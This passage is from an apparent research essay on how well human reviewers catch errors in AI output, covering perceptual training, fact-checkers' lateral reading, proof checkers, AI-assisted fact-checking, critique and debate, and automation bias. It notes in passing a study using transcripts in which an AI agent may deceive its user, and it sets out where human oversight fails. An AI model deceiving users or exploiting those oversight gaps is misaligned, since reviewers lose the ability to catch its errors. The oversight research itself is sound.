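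The improvement carried over to X-rays that participants had never seen. In the largest experiment, with 24 people, d′ on these X-rays rose from 0.08 to 0.74, which was still well short of expert performance. Participants were still guessing on the subtlest tumours after training, flagging 41% of the X-rays that contained them and 41% of the healthy ones. If the same is true of text, a few days of practice would help reviewers least with the subtle mistakes that matter most here.

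The researchers also tested people on X-rays from which they had cut out the tumour. Participants got better at classifying the images they had trained on, even with the tumour missing, but did not improve on new images. They had apparently learned irrelevant details, such as a slightly darker rib cage that happened to belong to a patient with cancer. Reviewers who practise on a small set of planted errors could learn similarly irrelevant patterns, such as the mistake usually being in the second paragraph. They would then do well in training without improving at work, so the final test has to use new material.

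### What one minute of instruction achieved

Hatcheries need to separate male chicks from females on the day they hatch, when the visible difference is a bump about the size of a pinhead. Professional sexers handle up to 1,000 birds an hour and are right about 99% of the time. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that sexers claim to have no idea how they decide in many cases. Philosophers and psychologists often cite them as proof that experts can know things that nobody could put into words.

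*Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) puts much of the chick sexer's skill into words. Irving Biederman had studied published pictures of the genital bump on and off for almost two decades without working out how males and females differed. He then asked a man who had sexed 55 million chicks to circle the important region in each picture. Once the researchers knew where to look, they could state a simple rule. The male's bump is rounded, and the female's is pointed or flat.

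People with no experience classified 18 pictures with 60.5% accuracy. One group then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to look and what shape to look for, and scored 84% on a second attempt. Another group, given no instruction, did not improve. Five professionals with an average of 24 years in the job scored 72% on the same pictures.

This does not mean the beginners had overtaken the professionals. The pictures came from articles about rare and difficult types, and in some the photography made a hollow look like a bump. A sexer working with a live chick can also press gently to change the shape, and opening the vent without hurting the bird takes practice. The professionals said they needed six weeks to three and a half months to reach 95% accuracy, and years to learn the rare types. Yet none of them recalled seeing a simple diagram during training, and Biederman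 and Shiffrar think an album of unusual cases would have shortened those years considerably.

Chick sexing weakens the case for trained recognition as much as it supports it, because a skill that seemed impossible to put into words turned out to consist partly of a single fact that beginners could memorise in a minute. Before an organisation decides that its reviewers need years of exposure, it could ask its best reviewer to circle what they look at, since the answer will sometimes fit on a checklist.

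### From pictures to algebra, code and argument

Kellman and Massey argue that people learn to see structure in symbols, so checking text, the form AI output often takes, may be partly a visual skill. They describe a study of 42 eighth and ninth graders who knew the rules of algebra but applied them slowly. In two 40-minute sessions, the students saw a series of equations and, for each, chose which of four others followed from it by a legal step. For instance, 6y + 5x − 20 = 43 leads to 6y − 20 = 43 − 5x, but not to 6y − 20 = 43 + 5x. Accuracy rose from about 57% to 85%. Although the students did not practise solving equations in the sessions, the time they took to solve one fell from about 28 seconds to 12.5, and they were just as fast two weeks later.

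Of the training studies, this one is the most relevant to written material, because telling a legal algebra step from an illegal one is close to what a reviewer does. The researchers measured the gain against the students' own earlier scores, so familiarity with the test may explain part of it. Also, anyone who can read the symbols can see an illegal algebra step on the page. Some faults in code are similar, such as a program that opens a file and never closes it. But if a programmer sets a tax rate to 19% when the legal rate is 20%, the code looks normal.

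An argument can contain a bad inference or a false premise. Someone who has marked hundreds of essays may sense that the leaflet's step from "sold without prescription" to "a double dose is harmless" is a leap, because people make the same leap on many subjects. A valid argument from a false premise has no such familiar flaw. Recognition could still help with facts if the reviewer has seen them often enough. A pharmacist who has read "4 g" in hundreds of leaflets may notice that "5 g" looks unfamiliar, even if they can't state the limit. That would be recognition without recall, but it would depend on remembering the particular number in some form, much as Postman supposed.

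### Recognising AI text and recognising AI error

People can learn to recognize text that AI has written. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, paid freelancers to read non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or a language model had written each one. In the test with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 56.7% of the AI articles and 51.7% of the human ones as AI-written. Five readers who often used the models for editing and other writing work flagged 92.7% and 4.0%. These averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.1 for the infrequent users and 3.2 for the frequent ones. The infrequent users were nearly as confident in their answers as the frequent users.

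Over five rounds with different models and disguises, the majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong about only one of 300 articles. The researchers gave them no training and never told them which answers were correct. Five readers are too few to tell whether using the models produced the skill or whether people who edit for a living already had it, but the difference is too large for luck to be a plausible explanation.

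The readers' explanations show what they had learned to see. About half mentioned vocabulary, such as "testament" and "crucial", and about a third mentioned sentence structure, such as lists that always had three items. The occasional users noticed some of the same features but misread them. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI and thought people were more likely than AI to write grammatically correct sentences, when the opposite was true.

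None of this measures the ability to find mistakes. Russell and colleagues did not investigate factual accuracy, and they picked articles that required no specialist knowledge. A reviewer of AI output usually already knows that an AI wrote it. If that reviewer treated an AI-like style as a sign of error, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate would both be close to 100%, and d′ would be zero. A fair test of error recognition would use texts by the same model in the same style, some with planted errors and some without.

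A model's stylistic habits can sometimes point to factual errors. One of the frequent users noticed that AI-written articles kept mentioning the same names, and the researchers found an Emily or a Sarah in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another reader checked whether quotations sounded natural. Invented experts and quotations are factual errors in a news article, so a reader who knows a model's habits could suspect some fabrications without knowing the subject. Those habits would not help the reader detect the wrong dose in the leaflet.

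Research on AI-generated faces also tests whether people can recognise AI output, not whether they can find errors in it, and the results are less encouraging. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) note that people often judge synthetic faces to be more realistic than real ones, and that earlier training programmes had mixed results. They tested 283 super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, and 381 people of typical ability, and found that the super-recognisers were better at detecting synthetic faces. They also designed training that drew attention to rendering artefacts, the small flaws left by image generators, but looking for these flaws is useful only while generators keep producing them.

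Knowing a face well does little to help people spot a fake photograph of it. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025) reports on pictures of celebrities made with ChatGPT and its image model DALL·E. People have learned from long experience to tell these celebrities apart, but that hasn't taught them to detect fakes. Similarly, a doctor who can tell two rashes apart at a glance may have no special ability to spot an AI system's mistakes about rashes.

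### Feedback and changing models

In all the medical training studies, participants got the right answer immediately after each attempt, and the answers were reliable. Surgeons had confirmed every hip fracture. In chick sexing, experts checked trainees' birds, and sexers who disagreed could cut a chick open and look. Most people who review AI output get worse feedback. A pharmacist who approves the leaflet with "5 g" in it may never hear about the mistake and will count the leaflet as correct. Years of such work could make reviewers more confident without making them better at catching errors.

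Perceptual learning can occur with or without feedback, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and the students in the hip study continued to improve during the final test, when nobody was correcting them. People can apparently learn to tell two sorts of thing apart through exposure alone, but exposure doesn't show them which sort is the mistake. The frequent users in the study by Russell and colleagues probably already knew which text was AI-generated, because someone who asks ChatGPT for a paragraph knows where it came from. But nothing in the paragraph marks its errors. An organisation that wants reviewers to learn to recognise errors therefore has to identify examples for them, by planting errors or by tracing real ones and reporting them back to the person who missed them.

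Hip fractures have changed little in fifty years, but AI companies replace their models every few months. OpenAI released o1-pro during the study by Russell and colleagues. One of the five frequent users had caught between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in each earlier round, but caught only 16.7% of those by o1-pro. This reader had come to associate slang and contractions with human authors, and the new model used both. When the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the usual signs of AI writing, the same reader caught none of its articles. The other four mostly coped, probably because they relied on different clues. Their agreement kept the majority vote accurate, which is a reason to have several people review important work. All the models in the study are now several generations old, so readers who learned to spot them may need new clues.

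Training on a model's errors probably becomes outdated in a similar way. If a new version stops inventing citations but begins to misread tables, reviewers trained to spot fake citations will find fewer faults and may conclude that there are fewer to find. Familiarity with correct work should last longer, because a correct leaflet on paracetamol contains the same limits whichever model wrote it. To gain that familiarity, reviewers have to read a lot of material that someone else has verified. They may also have to keep practising without help, since doctors who were used to AI assistance during colonoscopies appear to have found fewer growths when they worked without it.

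## The case for looking things up and following checking procedures

People who think references and procedures can replace memory can accept that reviewers seldom look up what they do not suspect, because an organisation can decide in advance what reviewers should look up. A pharmacist who follows a rule such as "check every dose against the national formulary" will catch the 5 g limit whether or not it looks odd.

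Rules like this take time to follow. If a leaflet contains 30 checkable claims and each takes a minute, the review lasts half an hour. A rule that covers only doses and drug interactions might cut that to five minutes, but somebody has to know that mistakes there do the most harm. That person needs to work it out only once for thousands of leaflets, whereas reviewers who rely on memory must each recall the right facts every time.

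### Fact-checkers leave the page

Some professionals already look things up before they have any particular doubt. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 first-year Stanford students judge websites on social and political issues.

One task was to compare articles about bullying from two American medical organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians has perhaps 200 to 500 members and split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article looked scientific, with an abstract, a list of references and a doctor's name. It advised schools against anti-bullying programmes that focus on particular groups of pupils.

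All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Half of the historians would not choose between the two, and 60% of the students preferred the College. Each group's descriptions of the College were scored for accuracy from 0 to 2, and the fact-checkers averaged 2, the historians 0.7 and the students 0.16. The fact-checkers also got full marks for their descriptions of the Academy, so they weren't just distrusting everything.

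On average, the fact-checkers left the College's opening page after 32 seconds to find out what other people had written about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this habit lateral reading, because fact-checkers open new tabs across the top of the browser instead of reading down the page. The historians who left the page took 88 seconds, and nine of the students never left it. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the page before he searched for the College's name. When he came back to the article, what he had found led him to read the harmless-looking phrase "no group should be singled out" as a coded reference to gay pupils and pupils of colour. He remarked that he would never have known this from the article alone.

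Most of the historians, who evaluate sources professionally, judged this one by its appearance. Seven of the ten commented on the references, which they generally took as a sign of quality. A language model can produce an equally respectable list in seconds. The historians also searched less skilfully than the fact-checkers. Another task used minimumwage.com, which presents itself as independent research but belongs to a public relations firm working for the restaurant and hotel industries. All ten fact-checkers identified the firm, taking just under three and a half minutes on average. Six of the historians identified it, taking about six minutes. One of the historians who didn't had searched for the site's name as separate words and got a page of results from the organisation she was trying to investigate.

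The fact-checkers were sometimes slower than the students. When participants had to find out who had paid for a lawsuit over teachers' job security, the students took 1 minute 42 seconds on average to name the right person, and the fact-checkers took 2 minutes 8 seconds. But 15 of the 25 students either failed or relied entirely on questionable sources, such as a campaign site. The fact-checkers spent longer reading the search results before clicking on anything, and nearly all of them found the name in an established news source.

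With ten people in a group, a few unusual individuals can change the result, and two of the historians worked much as the fact-checkers did. The tasks tested whether people could judge an organisation, which is different from finding one false sentence in an otherwise correct document. A single search can expose a front group and cast doubt on everything it publishes. A chatbot's answer has no such owner to investigate, so a reviewer has to check each claim against other sources, which takes much longer.

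Wineburg and McGrew acknowledge that lateral reading requires knowledge of its own. The fact-checkers knew which publications were trustworthy, how search engines order their results and how to phrase a query. This knowledge is useful across many subjects and is distinct from expertise in any one of them, such as paediatrics or labour economics. People can also learn it fairly easily. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) added lessons on fact-checkers' methods to an online university course on nutrition, and students read laterally more often afterwards.

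### A list of likely errors

A bad procedure can be worse than none. In the education magazine Phi Delta Kappan, the same researchers argued that the fact-checkers' success shows the weakness of checklists for judging websites. The College's page would have passed a checklist that required a qualified author, references and no advertisements. A useful checklist has to name faults that occur in practice and that reviewers tend to miss.

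*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) gives such a list for AI answers to questions about scientific papers. Two scientists on the research team asked an AI system 68 questions about their own papers and commented on its answers. The team then sorted the faults into types, such as invented terms, missed main points and fabricated citations. Next, they recruited ten other scientists through NASA's Langley Research Center. Each chose three papers they had written and asked twelve questions about them, so few reviewers could know the material better.

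The scientists first read the answers and commented freely. All ten noticed that the AI had misinterpreted something in their papers. Six mentioned invented content in general terms, but no more than three mentioned any specific type of it, and only one mentioned a fabricated citation. At least one scientist noticed a wrong citation by chance, after seeing a mistake in their own name. The scientists then worked through 34 questions based on the list of errors. The researchers report that eight scientists found fabricated citations this time, but identify only five of them.

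The scientists had written the papers, so missing knowledge cannot explain why they overlooked these citations at first. Comparing a page number or a co-author's name with the original takes a few moments and no expertise, but most of them did not think to do it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suspect that the scientists did not know how often language models invent citations, and that checking seemed too laborious in a two-hour session.

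The study had no control group, however. The scientists all commented freely first and used the list second, so they might have noticed some of the citations on a second reading without it. The researchers also did not report how often the scientists flagged correct citations, so the list may have helped them tell wrong citations from correct ones or only made them more suspicious. The answers came from Mixtral 8x7B, a small model far weaker than current ones, which may make different kinds of mistakes.

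The list added little for most other types of error, often because the scientists had already noticed them. The scientists also found errors that were not on the list. One had asked what a diffractive optic is, and the AI replied that it changes light through processes such as reflection, refraction, absorption and diffraction. The scientist objected that such a device works by diffraction, as its name implies, and not by the other processes. A reviewer from another field could have looked up the term, but would then have had to realise that the answer was wrong to include the other three, even though they are real optical processes.

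Martin-Boyle and colleagues propose that software compare citations with library databases while experts concentrate on errors that take an understanding of the field to catch. This would also spare the experts some of the 34 questions, which they found tiring.

### Letting software check every step

The strongest case for procedures comes from mathematics, where software can check an entire argument. A proof assistant such as Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results it has already accepted. Fatigue and the author's apparent confidence don't affect the result. A reviewer who relies on the kernel can accept a proof without following the argument.

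In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. These groups are the building blocks of the mathematics of symmetry, and the human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote the checked version in 24 days. The work exposed errors, mostly minor, that specialists had missed in the published arguments. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents, directed by one researcher, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

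The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement is the one people wanted. Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that for every whole number n greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. If the formal version had "for some n" instead of "for every n", the kernel would accept a proof for n = 3 alone, which mathematicians have had since the eighteenth century. A person could catch this error by reading one line, but only if they knew the theorem and how the formal language expresses "every".

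A reader who doesn't know a proof assistant's conventions can misunderstand even a short statement. In Lean, for example, a number divided by zero equals zero, and so does 3 − 5 when the numbers are natural numbers, which have no negatives. Reviewers also have to check definitions. The classification of finite simple groups lists 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, and its formal statement means what mathematicians intend only if all of them are defined correctly. Software has reduced the reviewer's task from thousands of pages to a statement and its definitions, but checking those can still take a specialist.

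Few fields have anything like a kernel. A pharmacy could program its software to reject any leaflet with a dose above the limit in a database, which would catch "5 g" every time. But somebody would have to enter the correct limit for each group of patients, and the program would not check a sentence such as "a double dose is harmless".

### When searching is not enough

In 2023 David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a test of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions to be "Google-proof", meaning a clever person from another field should not be able to answer them by searching. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled non-experts got 34% right, spending more than 30 minutes per question on average with unrestricted web access. It also reports that people who held or were working towards a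 doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% excluding questions that the experts later recognised as flawed.

Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%, and the non-experts did only slightly better than that after half an hour of searching. If people picked at random whenever they didn't know the answer, the non-experts knew only about 12% of the answers, compared with 53% for the experts.

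The question writers tried to make the answers hard to find by searching, so this gap is much larger than it would be for most claims in a leaflet or a news article. The participants also had to choose the right answer from four, whereas a reviewer has one answer and must decide whether it is wrong. Still, some AI output answers questions of this kind, and for those, web access is a poor substitute for training in the field.

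AI models have since overtaken the experts. Companies usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert testers answered correctly and most non-experts did not. When the test came out, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% on this subset. *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the AI testing company Vals AI, lists a top score of 95.45% as of September 2026. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because their scores are so close to the maximum.

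The comparison between people still holds, and better models make the non-experts' position harder. If non-experts disagreed with a leading model about one of these questions after half an hour of searching, they would usually be wrong. They would need a way to recognise the few cases in which the model was wrong, and searching the web did not give them one.

### Evidence, explanations and verdicts

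AI systems can also do the searching for a reviewer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind investigated what such a system should show. They recruited people online to rate whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models was accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations as evidence, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. On its own, the fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of the human raters.

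The researchers ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences with the least agreement, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Human reviewers could therefore contribute most on these sentences, and the researchers tested which parts of the AI's work helped reviewers.

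Individual raters without help judged 69.3% of the uncertain sentences correctly. Those who saw the search results and the quotations judged 73.3% correctly, and no other form of help clearly improved accuracy. The quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did no measurable harm where it was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86% where the AI was right but fell below that of unaided raters where it was wrong. This automation bias cancelled most of the benefit. The search results alone made no difference, perhaps because raters could easily run a search themselves.

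Quotations speed up the investigation and leave the judgement to the reviewer. When an explanation comes with a verdict, the reviewer has to resist that verdict if it is wrong. A reviewer who knows little about the subject can also assess a sentence from a reliable source more easily than a chain of reasoning.

Jain and colleagues then combined the two kinds of rater. The AI decided the sentences it was confident about, and people who saw the evidence voted on the other 280. Together they were right 91.3% of the time, better than either alone. These figures imply that the human vote was wrong about roughly 43 of the 280 uncertain sentences, and the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 that no person had seen. An organisation that uses an AI's confidence to choose what people check will miss the AI's confident mistakes, which made up about three-quarters of the remaining mistakes in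 this experiment.

The evidence also stopped helping once raters had more practice. In a later round with the same pool of people, unaided raters judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The sentences came from answers to all kinds of questions, so the raters had probably become better at checking in general rather than more knowledgeable about one field. Some of the improvement could also have come from weaker raters dropping out.

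### Sharing the work with the AI

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested two methods that give the AI a larger part in the decision. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Some items were questions about customs in different countries, and others were transcripts in which an AI agent might be deceiving its user. Three people judged each item under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's answer.

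In the first method, top-N assistance, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its three most likely answers, each with a short argument, and the person chose the final answer. The answers appeared in random order, without the model's confidence in them. The researchers hoped the alternatives would help people recognise when the model's top answer was wrong.

The other method, iterative subtask delegation, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash and worked as follows:

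1. The model divided the question into smaller ones and tried to answer each of them.
2. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which the person could edit, and left the others blank.
3. The person answered the remaining questions.
4. The model either broke down whatever was still unresolved or combined the answers into a final response for the person to review.

On questions that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, committees without help were right 36.7% of the time, but committees that saw its three candidate answers were right only 20.6% of the time. On Gemini's errors, accuracy fell from 36.2% without help to 21.8% with the subtasks. On questions the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points respectively, so overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. An organisation that measured only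 overall accuracy would have missed that its reviewers correctly answered about two-fifths fewer of the questions the AI got wrong.

People often missed the correct answer even when it was on the screen. When the model's top answer was wrong but one of its alternatives was right, people choosing from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in a test of deception and 16% of the time in a test about which of two replies a user had preferred. The subtasks left people little to do. On the questions about customs, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers itself.

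These comparisons are observational. The researchers collected data for each condition in separate studies and could not establish that they had assigned people at random, so differences between the groups may account for part of the result. They also defined the models' errors by how each model performed alone, which did not always reflect the advice people saw. The assistants had no web access, while the models working alone could search the web on two of the eight question sets.

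The assistant's inability to search matters most for questions that people can answer by looking something up. On one set of such questions, unaided committees answered about four-fifths correctly, presumably by searching, although the researchers did not record who searched. Seeing the assistant's three candidate answers lowered committee accuracy by 26.3 points. The answers were plausible and may have persuaded people that they did not need to look anything up.

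Breaking a question into steps makes it easier to check only if someone checks the steps. One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a Danish singer-songwriter and 60 years after a Danish film producer. One of the three unaided people found the answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, after almost ten minutes. The three people who worked with subtasks each named a different wrong director, because each had started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in.

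*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) had tested earlier versions of both methods. On questions where the AI had little confidence, showing people two candidate answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. They improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions, not by overriding wrong ones.

### Critics and debaters

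Another approach is to have an AI argue against the answer. In AI critique, a model lists the flaws it finds in a piece of work. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 experiment in which people who read such critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than they did unaided. In a debate, two models defend opposite answers before a judge, on the theory that refuting a false claim is easier than defending it.

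Jain and colleagues included a one-round debate in their experiment, in which raters read one AI-written argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. Raters did no better than without help, whether the AI's usual verdict was right or wrong. They may have ignored both arguments. This result is weak evidence about longer debates, in which each side can answer the other.

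A critique could help a reviewer who lacks the facts by giving them a specific claim to check. For example, a pharmacist can look up the claim "The maximum dose on page 2 is too high" in a minute. But an AI critic may miss the same errors as the AI writer. Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet and Gemini, which come from different companies, tended to fail on the same questions as each other (a correlation of 0.60) more than on the same questions as people (0.41). A second AI is therefore a less independent check than it seems, and a reviewer who consults only AI critics will miss errors that the models have in common.

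Recchia and colleagues also point out that most research on these methods records whether the judge reached the right verdict, not whether they found the real flaw. A reviewer who rejected the leaflet because a critic disliked its headings would get credit for catching the dosage error.

### Which steps lookup can replace

When reviewers investigate a possible error, they can look up almost everything they would otherwise have to recall, as long as a reliable source exists and they understand it. Checking procedures can also replace suspicion for errors that somebody has foreseen, such as a wrong dose or a missing warning. Reviewers still need knowledge to suspect an error that no rule covers, such as the extra processes in the description of the diffractive optic.

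Judgement is harder to replace. A pharmacist who looks up the usual limit of 4 g has to realise that this dose may be too high for a very light adult or one with liver disease, and that a leaflet for all adults should mention this. A good reference work includes that information, but the reviewer has to see that it applies, just as the reader of a formal proof has to see whether it proves the right theorem. Reviewers also have to act on what they read, and the people in these experiments often accepted a wrong answer from an AI when the right one was on the same screen.

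## The case that attention and deference matter more than knowledge

The fourth view holds that reviewers know enough to catch most of the errors they miss, but read past them or trust the machine over their own judgement. People who overlook a correct answer on the screen can also overlook one in their own memory. If this view is right, memorising more facts would help little, because reviewers are not using the facts they already have.

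### Moses on the Ark

If someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses brought aboard the Ark, most people say two, even though they know the Ark was Noah's and can say so later. This Moses illusion is the best-known example of knowledge neglect. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) traces it to experiments published in 1981 by Erickson and Mattson, who warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable. Participants who knew the relevant facts still answered the faulty questions 52% of the time.

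The usual explanation is that readers first compare a sentence roughly with what they remember, and inspect it more closely only if they find a mismatch. Moses and Noah are both male leaders in the Bible, and the animals and the Ark fit too, so the question passes the rough comparison. If the question names Nixon instead of Moses, the illusion disappears.

The "5 g" in the pharmacist's leaflet is easy to miss, like "Moses" in the question about the ark, because the drug and the unit are right and the number is about the right size. A limit of 40 g would be easier to notice, like "Nixon". The earlier calculation about remembered doses assumed that pharmacists miss errors of this size because their memory is imprecise. On the two-stage account, even a pharmacist who remembers the limit exactly may miss the error, because they may never compare the number in the leaflet with the one they remember.

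People who answer a question containing a wrong name seem to miss the error, rather than notice it and politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. In 1991, Reder and Kusbit told some people to ignore small errors and others to take every question literally. Ignoring the errors was easier, but it should have been harder if people noticed them first, since it would have taken an extra step.

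Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiments make politeness an even less likely explanation. In one, 98 students answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty, and could always choose "can't say". They chose it for 39% of the faulty questions and 11% of the sound ones, a d′ of about 1.0. They answered 49% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong. In later experiments, letting people win or lose money on their answers reduced the illusion only slightly. Ignorance also explains little of the illusion. In one of the experiments, excluding questions about facts that participants turned out not to know lowered the rate of missed errors from 54% to 52%.

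More recent work complicates the two-stage account. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) had people answer such questions under time pressure while doing a second mental task, then answer again with no time limit. Some people spotted the errors in their rushed first answers. Those who missed them were less confident, even at that stage, than they were about sound questions. Similarly, the students who sorted tissue samples detected disease on trials where they thought they were guessing. An organisation might therefore catch more errors by asking reviewers how sure they are of each claim and rechecking the ones they doubt.

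Specialists can miss errors in their own field even when they are looking for them. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) asked graduate students in biology and history to watch for errors while answering questions from both fields. One question was about the US state where the forty-niners searched for oil (they searched for gold, in California). The students missed fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat those errors later, but they still missed some, even when the wrong words were bold and underlined.

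The students almost certainly didn't skip a word that was bold and underlined. Cantor and Marsh think people often judge whether a statement sounds true without retrieving the fact, because this shortcut usually gives the right answer. Their participants were still in training, so people with decades of practice might use the shortcut less, or more because it has worked for them for so long.

### Familiar falsehoods

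Repetition also makes statements sound true, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues tested many researchers' assumption that the effect worked only on people who didn't know the facts. In their second experiment, which *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models* reanalyses, 39 people judged 176 statements as true or false. Half of the statements were false, half concerned facts that most people know, and half had appeared earlier in the experiment.

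According to Pacific Standard's *The Persuasive Power of Repeated Falsehoods*, reading a false statement made people more inclined to believe it later, even when they probably knew better. One such statement was that a sari is a short plaid skirt worn by Scots. Fazio and colleagues explain that a repeated sentence is easier to read, and that people sometimes rely on this ease instead of their knowledge.

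Repetition has a small effect on how true a statement seems. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs that weak results had gone unpublished, they estimated that repetition raises perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations. Most experiments on this effect use statements whose truth people are unlikely to know, and repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible statements seem truer.

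A small effect could still matter to someone who reads five drafts of the same leaflet. A pharmacist who has often read "4 g" may find "5 g" unfamiliar in the first draft, but it will look less strange by the fifth. Missed errors can also damage the knowledge reviewers rely on. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people who failed to notice an error in a question were more likely to give it as an answer on a later test, even if they had known the correct fact beforehand.

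### Deferring to the machine

The experiments on memory involve no AI, and reviewers have a further reason to let an error pass when it comes from a usually reliable system. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of decades of research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), describes two ways automation bias leads to mistakes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the pharmacist approves "5 g" because the AI wrote it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, as the pharmacist would by assuming the leaflet is safe because the dose-checking software raised no alarm.

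Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. They argue that it depends on attention, as does complacency, in which people monitor a machine too little because other tasks compete for their attention. A reviewer with a long queue may defer to the AI partly because it takes less time.

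Recent trials have tested whether doctors defer to language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the model's original, error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the AI.

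The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with partly wrong advice. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. Only half of the second group's cases contained wrong advice, so the gap in first-choice diagnoses on those cases was probably about twice as large, at nearly 30 percentage points.

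However, the trial had no group that worked without AI, so the first group may have done well partly because the AI suggested diagnoses they would have missed on their own. A doctor who follows wrong advice because they have no better idea lacks knowledge, and paying more attention might not help. The same problem affects a mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion*, in which even very experienced radiologists were right far less often when a supposed AI gave them the wrong category.

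*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) comes closer to separating deference from ignorance, because its 46 physicians answered the same cases alone and with a model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with help. When the model was wrong, they resisted its advice 92% of the time if it had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time if it had one. These resistance rates cover cases in which the physician's own answer differed from the model's, so many who gave in probably abandoned a correct answer.

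The physicians decided whether a citation supported the advice. Those who already found the advice convincing may have judged its sources generously, so something other than the citations may have changed their minds. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the quotations that helped raters in the experiment by Jain and colleagues, because those raters did not see the AI's verdict. A source may help people judge a claim for themselves when they see no verdict, but persuade them to accept an answer when it is shown with one.

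Pathologists deferred much less in the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 diagnoses they made with its assistance, but only 12 diagnoses met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The pathologists may have made some of the AI's other mistakes independently, so 12 is not the total number of AI errors they missed. Still, the trial shows that experts working with an AI that is rarely wrong do not always adopt its errors.

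In an experiment by Dong and colleagues, raters missed more than half of the planted errors, although their instructions were to verify the AI's scores and not copy them. They caught 51% of the errors that gave undeserved praise and 40% of those that gave undeserved criticism.

After seeing a planted error, the raters revised 21% of their own scores, but only 17% of those revisions (about 11 of 312 scores) moved towards the planted score. Missing an error did little damage in this experiment because the raters had already recorded their own scores, whereas a pharmacist who misses the "5 g" has approved it.

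### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Bottoms and colleagues varied how many of their questions contained errors and found that people were better at catching errors when errors were more common. But when people review the output of a good AI system, nearly everything they read is correct.

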